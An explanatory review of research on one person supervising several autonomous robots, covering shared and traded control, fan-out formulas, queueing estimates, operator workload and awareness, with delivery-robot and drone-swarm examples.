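# Rules for shared control when one person supervises several autonomous robots

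## What it means for one person to supervise several robots

In supervisory control, a person sets a machine's goals and steps in when needed, while the machine handles the moment-to-moment control. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces the concept to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan, who were studying how to control a robot from far away. Their robot only had to reach some goals alone, and a person would choose those goals along the way. Once a robot can do that for a few minutes at a stretch, its supervisor has free time, and it is tempting to assign them more robots.

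*Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from Woowa Brothers, the company behind the South Korean food delivery platform Baemin. When the company deployed its first four sidewalk robots in one Seoul neighbourhood in February 2025, a remote operator could oversee two or three of them. By December 2026, both the fleet and the number of robots one operator could oversee had grown to more than 20. The company credits a change in its monitoring system. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, but the system now gives them a task only when a robot needs a person.

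These are the company's own numbers, and the 99.2 percent is a share of distance, although the headline suggests a share of journeys. A robot waiting at a kerb for an answer covers no distance, so the remaining 0.8 percent is a poor measure of how busy the operator is.

Different trades call the person who oversees several robots an operator, a teleoperator or a remote assistant. "Supervisor" is the plainest word for this person, who can advise the robots, instruct them or take over from them.

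### How supervising differs from steering

Steering a machine by hand is a single loop. The person looks at the road or a screen and moves the controls, the machine responds, and the view changes. If the person looks away for a few seconds, nobody is controlling the machine during that time.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described supervisory control as two loops connected by a computer. The lower loop runs between the computer and the machine, without a person. In the upper loop, which can run much more slowly, the person sends goals and commands to the computer and receives reports back. Sheridan then split the computer into one that interacts with the person and one or more low-level computers that handle the physical task, often over a slow or delayed connection. One person can supervise several robots because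 a single station can coordinate many of these low-level computers.

Sheridan gave the supervisor six jobs: planning, giving commands, monitoring, discovering when the machine has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. For a delivery robot, this might mean picking a route, sending it off, glancing at a map now and then, noticing that the robot has stopped, telling it which way to go around roadworks, and remembering the roadworks the next morning. Only intervening could involve steering the robot, and often the supervisor can intervene without steering.

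Each robot has its own pair of loops. Crandall and Cummings (2007) point out in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* that the upper loops, which link the human to each robot, cannot all stay closed. To close the loop with one robot, the human has to attend to it and neglect the others.

Their experiment is a good small-scale version of the job. Participants had eight minutes to get simulated robots to carry objects out of a maze before it "blew up" with everything left inside. They could direct only one robot at a time, by clicking its button, setting a destination and, optionally, redrawing its path. The robot then navigated on its own. Warnings next to the buttons showed which robots had reached a destination, or had picked up an object and had no orders to leave. Before a robot could pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of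 the United States. This task stood in for the kind of visual judgement that a person might have to make for a real robot.

Crandall and Cummings describe a team of one person and several robots with a few time measures. Neglect time is the average time a robot can work without human attention before its expected performance falls below some threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, so neglect time depends on the owner's standards as well as on the robot. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to serve one robot before it can work alone again, including the time to work out the robot's situation, decide what to tell it, and enter the instruction. Wait time is how long a robot that needs attention stands idle or performs worse before the supervisor serves it. Researchers use these times to estimate fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run at once.

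### Control at the same moment and control in turns

Shared control, in the broad sense, is any arrangement in which a human and a machine both influence what a robot does. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguished two forms. The human and computer can both be active at the same time, which one might call blended control, or they can trade control, so that "at one time the computer is active, at another the human is."

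*Shared and Traded Telerobotic Visual Control* describes a robot arm with both blended and traded control modes. The arm carries a camera that has to keep its position relative to a target, which may be moving. In the blended mode, the person and the tracking software command different directions of motion at the same time. In the traded mode, control passes between them. Other blended systems combine the two steering commands into one, or have a motor push on the wheel or joystick the person is holding, so that the force from each acts directly on the other.

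Blending can work with several robots if they move as a group. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, had 20 people fly teams of simulated drones with a handle that pushed back against the hand. They could fly one drone while the others followed, drag several along as if by elastic, or move the centre of the whole formation and turn or stretch it. One hand movement makes sense for all the drones because they are doing one thing together. A person supervising robots with separate errands, such as delivery robots on different streets, can't hold a joystick for each one and so mostly trades control.

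Abbink and colleagues would not call that shared control. They reserve the term for blending, because in trading the human leaves the loop and comes back later. Earlier researchers did group blending and trading together, as kinds of supervisory control, according to Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) in *Shared Control/Autonomy*. The terminology matters mainly to someone searching the literature, because a paper with "shared control" in its title is probably about one person and one machine. Of the 195 recent papers on shared control and shared autonomy that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 32 blended the two inputs, 12 traded control and only 10 dealt with controlling several robots.

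Abbink and colleagues say that trading control is the better choice when the human can safely attend to something else and still have enough time to get back into the loop and respond well. This only works if the system can accurately identify every situation that requires a human and report it in time. This is difficult because what a robot can do depends on its surroundings, and its limits can shift suddenly in ways its operator did not expect. Aviation has traded control between pilots and automation for decades, and Abbink and colleagues list problems that persist there, including lost skills, too much reliance on the machine, and trouble over who has the authority to switch control.

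### Remote assistance and remote driving

People who work on automated road vehicles make a related distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant human gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the human steers, brakes or accelerates.

According to AVSC (2023), an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, assistance typically starts when a vehicle meets a situation its designers did not prepare it for. The vehicle puts itself in a low-risk state, usually by stopping, and requests help. A remote human then offers guidance or a recommendation without taking direct control. Pulling over and stopping is also the usual safe fallback, which is what a robot does when no human answers.

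Official definitions broadly agree on what remote assistance is but differ on whether it includes urgent safety interventions. The January 2026 draft of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a remote driver as someone who performs part or all of the driving task in real time from outside the vehicle. Under the draft, a remote assistant can supply information, advice or revised goals, and can also prompt the vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance. A supervisor who urgently orders a car to pull over is therefore still an assistant under the Californian draft, but it is doubtful that they would be one under the British definition.

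A remote driver works in the fast loop and can't turn to another robot until the manoeuvre is over. An assistant works only in the slow loop, so they can tell one robot to pass the skip on the left and turn to the next while the first is still moving. Advice also works much better than steering over a poor connection. The same is true for sidewalk robots, though they are slower and the stakes are usually lower.

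### A fixed team or a pool

There are two basic ways to staff such an operation. In one, each supervisor is solely responsible for a fixed team of robots, as the participants in Crandall and Cummings's maze were. In the other, any robot in the fleet can send a request to a pool of supervisors, and whoever is free takes it. Robotaxi companies, which have many more cars than people on shift to help them, use pools. With only one supervisor the two arrangements are the same, so if a single operator does cover the whole Baemin fleet in Seoul, the company has not yet had to choose between them.

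The supervisor of a fixed team has probably been following the same robots all morning and knows, for example, that robot four keeps getting stuck outside the same café. It's also clear who should respond when a robot needs help. But two robots on the same team may need help at once while the supervisor at the next desk has nothing to do.

A pool of supervisors evens out the load, but whoever picks up a request may never have seen that robot or street, and working out the situation adds to interaction time. The pool also needs a way to decide who takes each request and how much the next supervisor is told about the last one's instructions to the robot.

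### An invented delivery team

For example, one supervisor at a desk might oversee a fixed team of sidewalk delivery robots. Each robot runs alone for 270 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of help (its interaction time). Both numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real company's robots.

In those 30 seconds the supervisor opens the robot's camera view, sees, for example, a van parked across the pavement, picks a way around it and sends the instruction. The robot then operates on its own again. If the supervisor is busy with another robot when the 270 seconds run out, this robot stops at the edge of the pavement and its wait time begins.

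Real robots are much less regular than this. Some would go half an hour without trouble and then need help three times on one street corner. Fixed numbers make it easier to see what happens as the team grows.

### The four occasions for a norm

In this setting, a norm is a rule about who may decide, who must ask and who gives way. People may agree on a norm or have it imposed on them. It can be a line in a staff handbook or a time limit in the robot's software. The delivery team needs norms in four situations.

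- Asking. The van leaves a gap on the road side. Perhaps the robot may use the gap on its own authority, perhaps it must get approval first, or perhaps it may go ahead unless the supervisor objects.
- Queueing. Two robots request help within the same half-minute. One is carrying soup that is getting cold, and the other has stopped across a wheelchair ramp. If the supervisor simply takes requests in order of arrival, the soup may well come first.
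- Handing over. The supervisor decides to drive the robot past the van by hand. Both sides need to know from what moment the robot has stopped steering, and afterwards from what moment it has started again.
- Disagreeing. The supervisor tells the robot to cross the street now, and the robot's sensors detect a cyclist. Someone or something has to give way, and there may be about a second to settle which.

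Even if a team writes no norms, its software sets some by serving requests in a certain order and responding in a certain way when a command conflicts with a sensor reading. Whoever programmed that behavior may not have thought of it as a decision about authority.

Norms get more complicated when several people are around the robot. Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, discuss a robot that helps a nurse lift or reposition a patient's limb. Doctors, trainees, relatives and the patient may all be talking within range of its microphones, and most of what they say is not a command. The system has to account for who may currently command, approve or interrupt each part of the task. Grubert and colleagues also worry about mode confusion, where a person misjudges whether they are supervising the robot or controlling it directly.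 A delivery supervisor who looks away from a robot, wrongly believing that it has resumed steering, has made this mistake.

### Before work, during work, or by software

People can negotiate norms before work starts. For example, the delivery company, its supervisors and perhaps the city could agree that no robot enters a roadway without approval. They could record this in a work agreement, an explicit list of which decisions the human makes and which the machine makes. Negotiating early gives everyone time to think, but they have to guess which situations will come up.

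Norms can also change during work. A supervisor who has approved the same detour five times might let the robots take it without asking until the van moves. Grubert and colleagues describe an experienced worker who hands one step of a task to a trainee and keeps the right to approve or interrupt it. Norms changed this way fit the situation better than those written the week before, but changing them takes attention, and a busy supervisor has little to spare.

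The remaining option is to let software adjust the shares of control. Hagenow and colleagues use the term "arbitration law" for the rule that determines how a system combines human and machine input. They cite an earlier survey that distinguished systems in which the human adjusts the robot's level of autonomy by hand from systems that adjust it automatically, based on sensing and inference. The delivery company could, for example, have its robots request help less often when the queue is long. This would reduce the supervisor's workload when it is heaviest, but the same robot, facing the same van, would sometimes wait for approval and sometimes enter the road without it, depending on how busy the supervisor is.

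## Estimating how many robots one person can supervise

A supervisor can approve every detour for two robots without much trouble, but with twenty, the same rule might leave many of them stopped, waiting for approval. Anyone choosing rules therefore needs a rough estimate of fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once. Early estimates were too high, mainly because they left out the time robots spend waiting.

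### Activity time over interaction time

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, proposed a simple ratio:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is the time from when a person gives a robot a command until the robot stops making useful progress or gets a new command. A car is active for about as long as its driver steers it, so the ratio of activity time to steering time is about one, and a person can drive only one car at a time.

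Interaction time is hard to measure because people spend most of it thinking. Olsen and Wood instead measured activity time and fan-out, then calculated interaction time from them. Software could log activity time. To measure fan-out, they gave each person 18 simulated robots, far more than anyone could use, and counted at regular intervals how many were active. Adding robots one at a time until the team stopped improving would be closer to what an employer wants to know, but it takes many more trials.

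The participants searched mazes for ten targets. They raced in groups of eight for cash prizes, because some earlier participants had collected their fee without trying very hard. All the robots had the same controls but differed in how they handled obstacles. The simplest stopped at any obstacle, and people kept an average of 1.46 of them active. The average was 2.94 for robots that bounced off obstacles and 5.11 for robots that planned a path around nearby ones. When Olsen and Wood cut the density of obstacles from 35 to 22 percent, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.09. A company that tests its robots in a quiet suburb could therefore badly overestimate how many a supervisor can run downtown.

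If the ratio is right, dividing activity time by fan-out should give about the same interaction time for all three robots, since their controls were identical. It did in the first races, but this indirect test didn't always work. When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots, the calculated interaction effort rose from about 2.5 when people kept 1.6 robots active to 3.5 when they kept 4.4 active. Their explanation is that with more robots, people spend longer choosing which one to help and remembering what it was doing. An interaction time measured with two robots is therefore probably too short for a team of ten.

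### Neglect time over interaction time, plus one

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. A robot that runs alone for its neglect time (NT) and then needs its interaction time (IT) takes up IT / (NT + IT) of the supervisor's time. Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into all of the supervisor's time:

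fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the formula in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. While one robot runs alone, the supervisor has time to serve NT/IT others, and the "plus one" counts the first robot.

The two formulas agree if a robot keeps working while the supervisor helps it. If the robot stands still, the neglect-time formula gives a fan-out one higher than Olsen and Wood's ratio. For example, if a delivery robot drives for 270 seconds and then stands still for 30 seconds while the supervisor helps it, the fan-out is 9 by Olsen and Wood's ratio and 10 by the neglect-time formula. In a team of ten such robots, nine drive while the tenth gets help. Olsen and Wood's ratio includes only the nine that are driving, while the neglect-time formula includes all ten.

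A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down can lengthen its neglect time, because the robot then takes longer to reach its next obstacle. This would increase fan-out, but the food would arrive later.

### Measuring neglect time with a second task

Olsen and Wood tried measuring neglect time by sending a robot towards a random goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. The times were much too long, because in practice people saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early. They also didn't trust the robots to solve small problems, so they gave them shorter tasks than the robots could have managed.

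Crandall and colleagues had forty students guide simulated robots through mazes and made them neglect each robot for set periods. A student could serve a robot for as long as they liked, then click a button to leave it. The software then kept them away from that robot for between 5 and 60 seconds, with the length chosen at random in most cases. Meanwhile, the student served a second robot or did two-digit sums.

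Throughout each trial, the software recorded how fast each robot approached its goal, relative to the fastest it could have. Averaging these records over many trials gives one curve for how performance falls while a robot is neglected and another for how it recovers while the person services it. The researcher picks the lowest acceptable performance and reads neglect time and interaction time from the curves.

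After 30 seconds of neglect, robots that followed a list of waypoints performed at about 40 percent of capacity, while robots that people steered by joystick, or told only what to do at the next junction, were at or near zero. Crandall and colleagues then repeated the test with a real robot in a condemned building, with Tetris as the second task. Neglect again reduced performance less with the waypoint method. But the robot estimated its position imprecisely, so its waypoints were sometimes in the wrong place, and this time guiding it junction by junction gave better peak performance. Because results can differ between robots and settings, a delivery company would need to measure its own robots on the streets where they operate.

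### Adding the time robots wait

Both formulas assume that the supervisor turns to a robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A robot may wait in a queue because the supervisor is busy with another robot. It may also wait because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to lost situation awareness. They describe a third kind of waiting, while the supervisor works out what to do, but this is already part of interaction time.

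In one experiment, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Once a participant had selected a drone in trouble, it waited 82 seconds on average for a solution. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, and 264 seconds when the participant hadn't noticed they were waiting. These unnoticed waits made up 63 percent of all waiting in the 7-event session and 72 percent in the 13-event session.

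In the harder session, including the waits lowered estimated capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on which planning software participants used. The drop was 36 percent even when the drones armed and fired on their own unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. People struggled most with software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough.

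The correction treats a robot's wait as if it used up the supervisor's time. This makes sense for unnoticed waits, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded these only when the participant wasn't doing anything else, but less sense for queues. While one robot queues, the supervisor is serving another, so the formula counts the same seconds twice. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit rather than a prediction, but a real team with long queues and few unnoticed waits could probably exceed it.

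### The estimate for the delivery team

In the delivery team, using illustrative times, each robot works alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, so the ideal estimate is 270/30 + 1 = 10 robots. Helping all ten takes 300 seconds, which is one cycle, so the supervisor would have no idle time.

If each robot also waits an illustrative 24 seconds for help, the estimate falls to 270/54 + 1 = 6. A full cycle then lasts 324 seconds, and the supervisor spends 180 of those seconds serving the six robots. The supervisor's utilisation, the share of working time spent serving robots, is therefore about 56 percent. The examples from here on use a team of six robots.

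If every robot ran for exactly 270 seconds and needed exactly 30, the team would soon settle into a rotation and even ten robots would never wait. Waiting arises because real times vary. Suppose that both times vary randomly around their averages (strictly, that they follow exponential distributions), and that the supervisor notices every request and answers them in order. The standard queueing model for one mechanic who looks after several machines then gives these figures:

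| Robots in the team | Average wait | Supervisor busy | Robots driving, on average | Corrected estimate using that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 seconds | 39% | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 22 seconds | 56% | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 38 seconds | 71% | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 61 seconds | 83% | 7.5 | 4.0 |

A problem with the corrected formula is that its estimate depends on the size of the team used to measure wait time, as the last column shows. If the company timed its waits with four robots, it would conclude that a supervisor could run seven, but if it used ten, it would conclude that the limit was four. The estimate matches the size of the team timed only at about six robots. It is therefore best to measure wait time with a team about the size one plans to run.

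A team of ten robots still gets more done than a team of six, because about two and a half more robots are moving on average. Whether the four extra robots are worthwhile depends on how much trouble a stopped robot causes. A minute's wait matters little if the robot is beside a wall, but a lot if it is blocking a wheelchair ramp.

### Robots that differ or affect each other

The formulas also assume that all the robots are identical. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to serve all the others. Suppose the delivery company replaces one of its six robots with an older model that runs alone for only 120 seconds. Serving the other five could take 150 seconds, so the team fails the check, even though its average neglect time is still 245 seconds, which would suggest a limit of nine robots. The check is strict, since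 the other five won't often all need help during the same two minutes, but it shows when one robot needs attention too often, which the average does not.

Another assumption is that the robots are independent, meaning that no robot can do another's job or affect how well another performs. To test this, Crandall and colleagues measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people and used those times to predict how fast other people would complete a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, teams with mostly less capable robots finished much faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so people stationed robots in different areas and ignored those with no goal nearby.

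A delivery supervisor can't do this once each robot is carrying an order. If stops on a street aren't independent, they are more likely to cluster, because one burst water main can stop several robots within a minute. If all six stop at once, the last one waits 150 seconds even if the supervisor never pauses. Demand also varies over the day, so a team that works well at three in the afternoon may be too large at dinner time. The company should therefore measure its times during the busiest hour and look at the longest waits as well as the average.

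The predictions ranked the three-robot teams in almost the right order, even where the predicted times were wrong. Fan-out estimates are probably more useful for comparing two designs than for deciding how many robots to assign to one person.

Finding how many robots one person can supervise requires testing several team sizes. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, reviewed 35 non-military experiments with teams of up to 20 robots and found that few researchers had looked for the point at which another robot stops helping. Two studies put it at nine robots, and Crandall and Cummings found a plateau at about six. Much of this research simulates search and rescue, so these limits may not apply to deliveries.

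### Staffing below the maximum

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the table above, the supervisor passes that point at eight robots. The queueing model leaves out the effects of fatigue and hurry, so its figures for eight and ten robots are probably too optimistic.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010), in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, give a different reason to leave spare capacity. They simulated robots that each needed a person 10 percent of the time, as the delivery robots do, which gives a maximum fan-out of ten. The team performed best when the supervisor left half of that capacity unused. In their model, a robot's performance rises while someone serves it and then falls until the next visit. A supervisor with time to spare can return before performance has fallen far.

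Whetten and colleagues warn that the best amount of spare capacity depends on their modelling assumptions, and they left out human errors and the burden of switching between robots. Delivery robots also fit the model poorly. They mostly either drive or stand still, so checking on a moving robot early often achieves nothing, though it helps if the supervisor notices a parked van in time to send the robot down another street. The evidence on utilisation is a better reason to limit each supervisor to six robots.

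### Several supervisors sharing robots

Whetten and colleagues also ran an experiment with 48 people, 16 of whom worked alone and 32 in pairs. Participants used six simulated robots to search for bombs inside buildings, and some also had eight robots for clearing mines outdoors. Partners shared all the robots and could talk through a chat window. If they gave a robot conflicting commands, it followed the latest one.

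Each person ran fewer robots and got less done when working in a pair. In the version with only bombs, people in pairs ran 2.19 robots each, compared with 3.47 for people working alone. Pairs found about seven bombs on average, and people working alone found five. With mines added, pairs cleared about 30 and people working alone cleared 28. Whetten and colleagues attribute much of this to the task. There were only five buildings to search, and most of the mines lay near the entrances, so the easy ones soon ran out. The experiment can't show how much a pair would have achieved with plenty of work left.

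The work was much easier for pairs, though. In the version with mines, people in pairs answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27 percent less time pressure. In many pairs, one partner took the mines and the other took the bombs. Pairs that divided the mine-clearing robots more unevenly found more mines, with a correlation of 0.89. This correlation may overstate the value of specialising, because someone who runs many mine-clearing robots will widen the gap with their partner and also clear more mines, whatever the partner does.

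Sharing can also shorten queues, since a robot has to wait only when every supervisor is busy. Under the same illustrative assumptions as in the table, if two delivery supervisors have fixed teams of six robots each, a stopped robot waits 22 seconds on average. If they share all twelve robots, it waits 9 seconds. But if unfamiliar robots and streets raise interaction time from 30 to 40 seconds, each stop under sharing lasts 62 seconds, including the wait, compared with 52 seconds in fixed teams. A company that pools its supervisors should therefore give them a quick way to see what has just happened to a robot.

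### Current figures from Seoul

The Baemin fleet in Seoul is a recent example of a high ratio outside the laboratory. The figures come from a company statement of 2 December 2026, not from a controlled study. In *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*, 변 (2026) reports that one operator handled two or three robots at launch, more than ten by April 2026 and more than 20 in December. Over the whole period, remote interventions per delivery fell to about one-eighth of their initial level, according to Lee.

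The neglect-time formula can account for part of that growth. A fan-out of 2.5 at launch would mean that neglect time was 1.5 times interaction time. If neglect time then grew eightfold and nothing else changed, fan-out would rise to 13. The rest might come from quicker interventions or from the new monitoring system.

One operator may also be able to oversee 20 robots because most of them aren't moving at any given time. The fleet covers more than 7,000 kilometres a month and operates 14 hours a day, so the robots together travel about 17 kilometres per hour of service. At an assumed walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, only three or four of the 20 would be moving at a typical moment, although more would be at busy times. The others might be loading, waiting at a crossing or standing by for an order. Overseeing 20 robots under these conditions is much easier than overseeing 20 that are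 all moving.

A ratio of robots to remote operators can also leave out other staff. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes fieldwork in which field operators quietly followed delivery robots along their routes, while shop staff loaded the food and dealt with problems in separate apps. Woowa Brothers may not work this way, but comparing its ratio with another company's first requires knowing how many people each company has out on the street.

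## How supervising several robots strains attention

With six robots, the delivery supervisor spends an average of 56 percent of the time serving robots that have stopped (an illustrative figure). That figure doesn't count the attention needed to remember roughly where the other robots are, answer messages from shops, and judge whether a robot paused at a crossing is stuck or just waiting for the lights. Two supervisors can therefore have the same figure even though one copes easily and the other is close to missing something.

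### Measuring workload and awareness

Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate how mentally and physically demanding it was, how rushed they felt, how well they did, how hard they worked and how frustrated they were. People use such scales differently, so comparing one person's ratings under two conditions is more reliable than comparing two people's ratings. The ratings also come too late to help a supervisor who is struggling during the task.

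Situation awareness is harder to measure. *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision* (Wong and Seet, 2017) uses the standard three-level definition: perceiving what is around the robot, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers test all three levels by freezing a simulation, hiding the display and asking questions about it. The simpler Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) has people rate their own understanding, how much attention they had to give and how much the task demanded.

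*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which SAGAT measured what people knew, while SART was closer to a measure of how confident they felt. A supervisor who is confident but wrong could therefore get a good SART score. However, SAGAT works only in a simulator because it requires freezing the scene, which is impossible on a real street.

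Physiological estimates use signals such as heart rate, breathing and voice, which can be measured continuously without interrupting anyone. But these signals also have other causes. Stress, in particular, raises heart rate even when there is little to do. Utilisation is the easiest measure to collect because the software can log it, but a minute of easy approvals counts the same as a minute of puzzling over a blocked junction.

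### Switching between robots

Each time a supervisor turns to another robot, they have to work out where it is, what it was doing and why it stopped. Wong and Seet argue that supervising several robots differs from supervising one because of this repeated effort and the need to keep a mental picture of every robot. In Olsen and Wood's maze races, interaction effort likewise rose as people kept more robots active. If switching adds ten seconds to each 30-second intervention, the ideal limit for the delivery team falls from ten robots to fewer than eight (270/40 + 1, again with illustrative times).

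An observer can time how long the supervisor takes to give a robot its first instruction after opening its camera view. If this delay grows with the number of robots while the instructions stay much the same, switching between robots is probably the cause.

Eye movements give more detail but are harder to interpret. *Attune* (Zhou, 2026) describes a tool that records where a person looks while watching several robots. The person then replays the recording and explains why their gaze shifted. Gaze patterns varied between people, so the same number of glances might reflect a good routine in one supervisor and confusion in another.

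Some shifts of attention are also more demanding than others. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) scores the attention of people assembling parts alongside a robot. It gives the highest weight to shifts between reading instructions and assembling parts, then divides the weighted total by the observation time. A delivery company could likewise give more weight to a jump between two streets than to a glance from a robot's camera to its position on the map. Because someone has to choose the weights, the score is better for comparing two screen layouts than for deciding whether a supervisor has too much to do.

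### Losing track of unattended robots

While the supervisor concentrates on one robot, their knowledge of the others goes out of date. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The drones flew themselves, but the pilots had to deal with lost GPS signals and collision warnings. Three times in each seven-minute mission, the experimenter froze the simulation and asked situation-awareness (SAGAT) questions, such as how many drones had stopped and why.

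The average score on questions about the drones fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Scores on questions about the progress of the inspection fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. The pilots still had a fair idea of how the mission was going, but they were losing track of which drones were in trouble. With only six pilots, the exact scores mean little, and the test got harder as the fleet grew because there were more GPS failures to track. The result fits Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, where drones waited far longer when nobody had noticed them than when they were in a queue.

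People can also misjudge the robot they are attending to. Wong and Seet describe a rescue-robot competition in which one supervisor didn't realise that the robot's camera was pointing to one side. The robot kept hitting things, and the team wasted more than half its time.

A trainer could test for lost awareness by covering the screen during a practice session and asking the supervisor which robots are standing still and why. In the logs of a real shift, the sign is a robot's request for help that goes unanswered even though the supervisor isn't helping another robot.

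### Interruptions

Interruptions can come from the robots or from elsewhere. *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, by Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, compares the two in a study at the University of Waterloo. In the study, 39 people watched video from either four or nine robots and reported any that stopped, circled on the spot or kept turning from side to side. Each person completed three rounds, with two minutes of monitoring in each: one without interruptions, one in which they had to leave the monitoring screen to answer questions about a possibly faulty robot, and one in which they had to leave it to retype a message to a colleague.

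Neither kind of interruption significantly changed how many faults people reported or how quickly they responded. The number of robots mattered much more. If a robot failed during an interruption, Dahiya and colleagues started timing the response only when the participant returned to monitoring. The measured times therefore leave out delays during the interruption, such as when a delivery robot blocks a ramp while its supervisor types a message, so the result can't show that interruptions are harmless.

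Interruptions made the work feel harder, and messages did so more than robot questions. On a 20-point scale, people rated switching to the messages about 2.8 points harder than switching to the robot questions, and returning to monitoring after the messages about 3.2 points harder than returning after the questions. Dahiya and colleagues suggest postponing unrelated tasks and perhaps giving monitoring and fault correction to different people.

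The delivery company could easily try postponing interruptions, for example by holding a shop's question about a late order until the supervisor has finished with the current robot. Having one person spot faults and another correct them is more expensive, and the second person then needs a briefing from the first. To see whether interruptions are a problem, the company could compare how long robots wait when their requests arrive during a call or message with how long they wait at other times.

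### Overload in bursts

The best-known evidence on large teams comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's work at the final field exercise in November 2021. In a mock town on an army base, a commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sent out small drones and ground robots to gather information, find a target and secure it. Coded tags stood in for bombs, enemies and bystanders. Two people who had helped develop the system took turns as commander.

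Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, while other equipment recorded speech and background noise. Neural networks turned these signals into scores for mental, physical, auditory and speech workload. Adams and colleagues combined the scores into a single number from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

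Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable workload estimates reached the overload threshold, which is about 3 percent, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours of data. The share was 16 percent in the first 35 minutes on the day important visitors came to watch, when the commander had to get every vehicle moving at once.

The longest overload came the following day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The communication network had been failing, and the team had just restarted the system with only 30 simulated vehicles. The commander was trying to issue orders that wouldn't go through. Failing equipment can evidently overload a supervisor even with a modest number of vehicles, so a company that tests only when its equipment is working well will miss some of the worst overloads.

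The estimates are fairly rough. An eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task, supervising a single aircraft. That average could hide moments when the commanders had too much to look at. Stress, on the other hand, probably pushed the physical scores too high. The commanders' own ratings were usually lower than the estimates.

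The "100 robots" were not all moving at once, because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. On the visitors' day, one commander started with 91 physical vehicles, later added 30 simulated ones, and deployed 103 different vehicles in total. On the largest shift, with 140 physical and 50 simulated vehicles, both commanders split the area between them. Other people changed batteries and watched for safety throughout the exercise.

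Wong and Seet explain that an overloaded person often drops the less urgent parts of the job. One of Xu and colleagues' pilots could plan better routes with a small fleet, but said that with a large one, "my priority is to keep everyone safe." An overloaded delivery supervisor might only respond to alarms instead of sending robots around known roadworks in advance.

### Why a swarm differs from separate robots

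Adams told Oregon State University that a commander picks a play and adjusts it, much as a quarterback does. The commander could order a survey of a building, and the software would choose nearby vehicles with the right cameras. The vehicles planned their own paths and usually tried to clear their own blockages. The commander gave one order meant for almost sixty vehicles. If giving an order like that took, say, a minute, the commander would spend about a second per vehicle.

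Delivery robots on separate errands don't offer this saving, so each stop takes the full 30 seconds. A swarm can also lose a few drones and still survey the building.

The OFFSET commanders sometimes had to handle vehicles individually, and they struggled when they did. One commander felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles and had to send orders to specific ones. Positioning a ground robot within a couple of feet of a tag was also painstaking. These tasks were among the hardest in the exercise and the most like supervising delivery robots, so the study is weak evidence that one person could supervise 100 delivery robots.

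### When the number of robots changes

The number of robots in a team can change during a shift as batteries run down or orders come in. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether the previous team size affects how hard the current one feels. They showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate their workload. The number of drones changed by two at a time in one study and by four to sixteen in the other.

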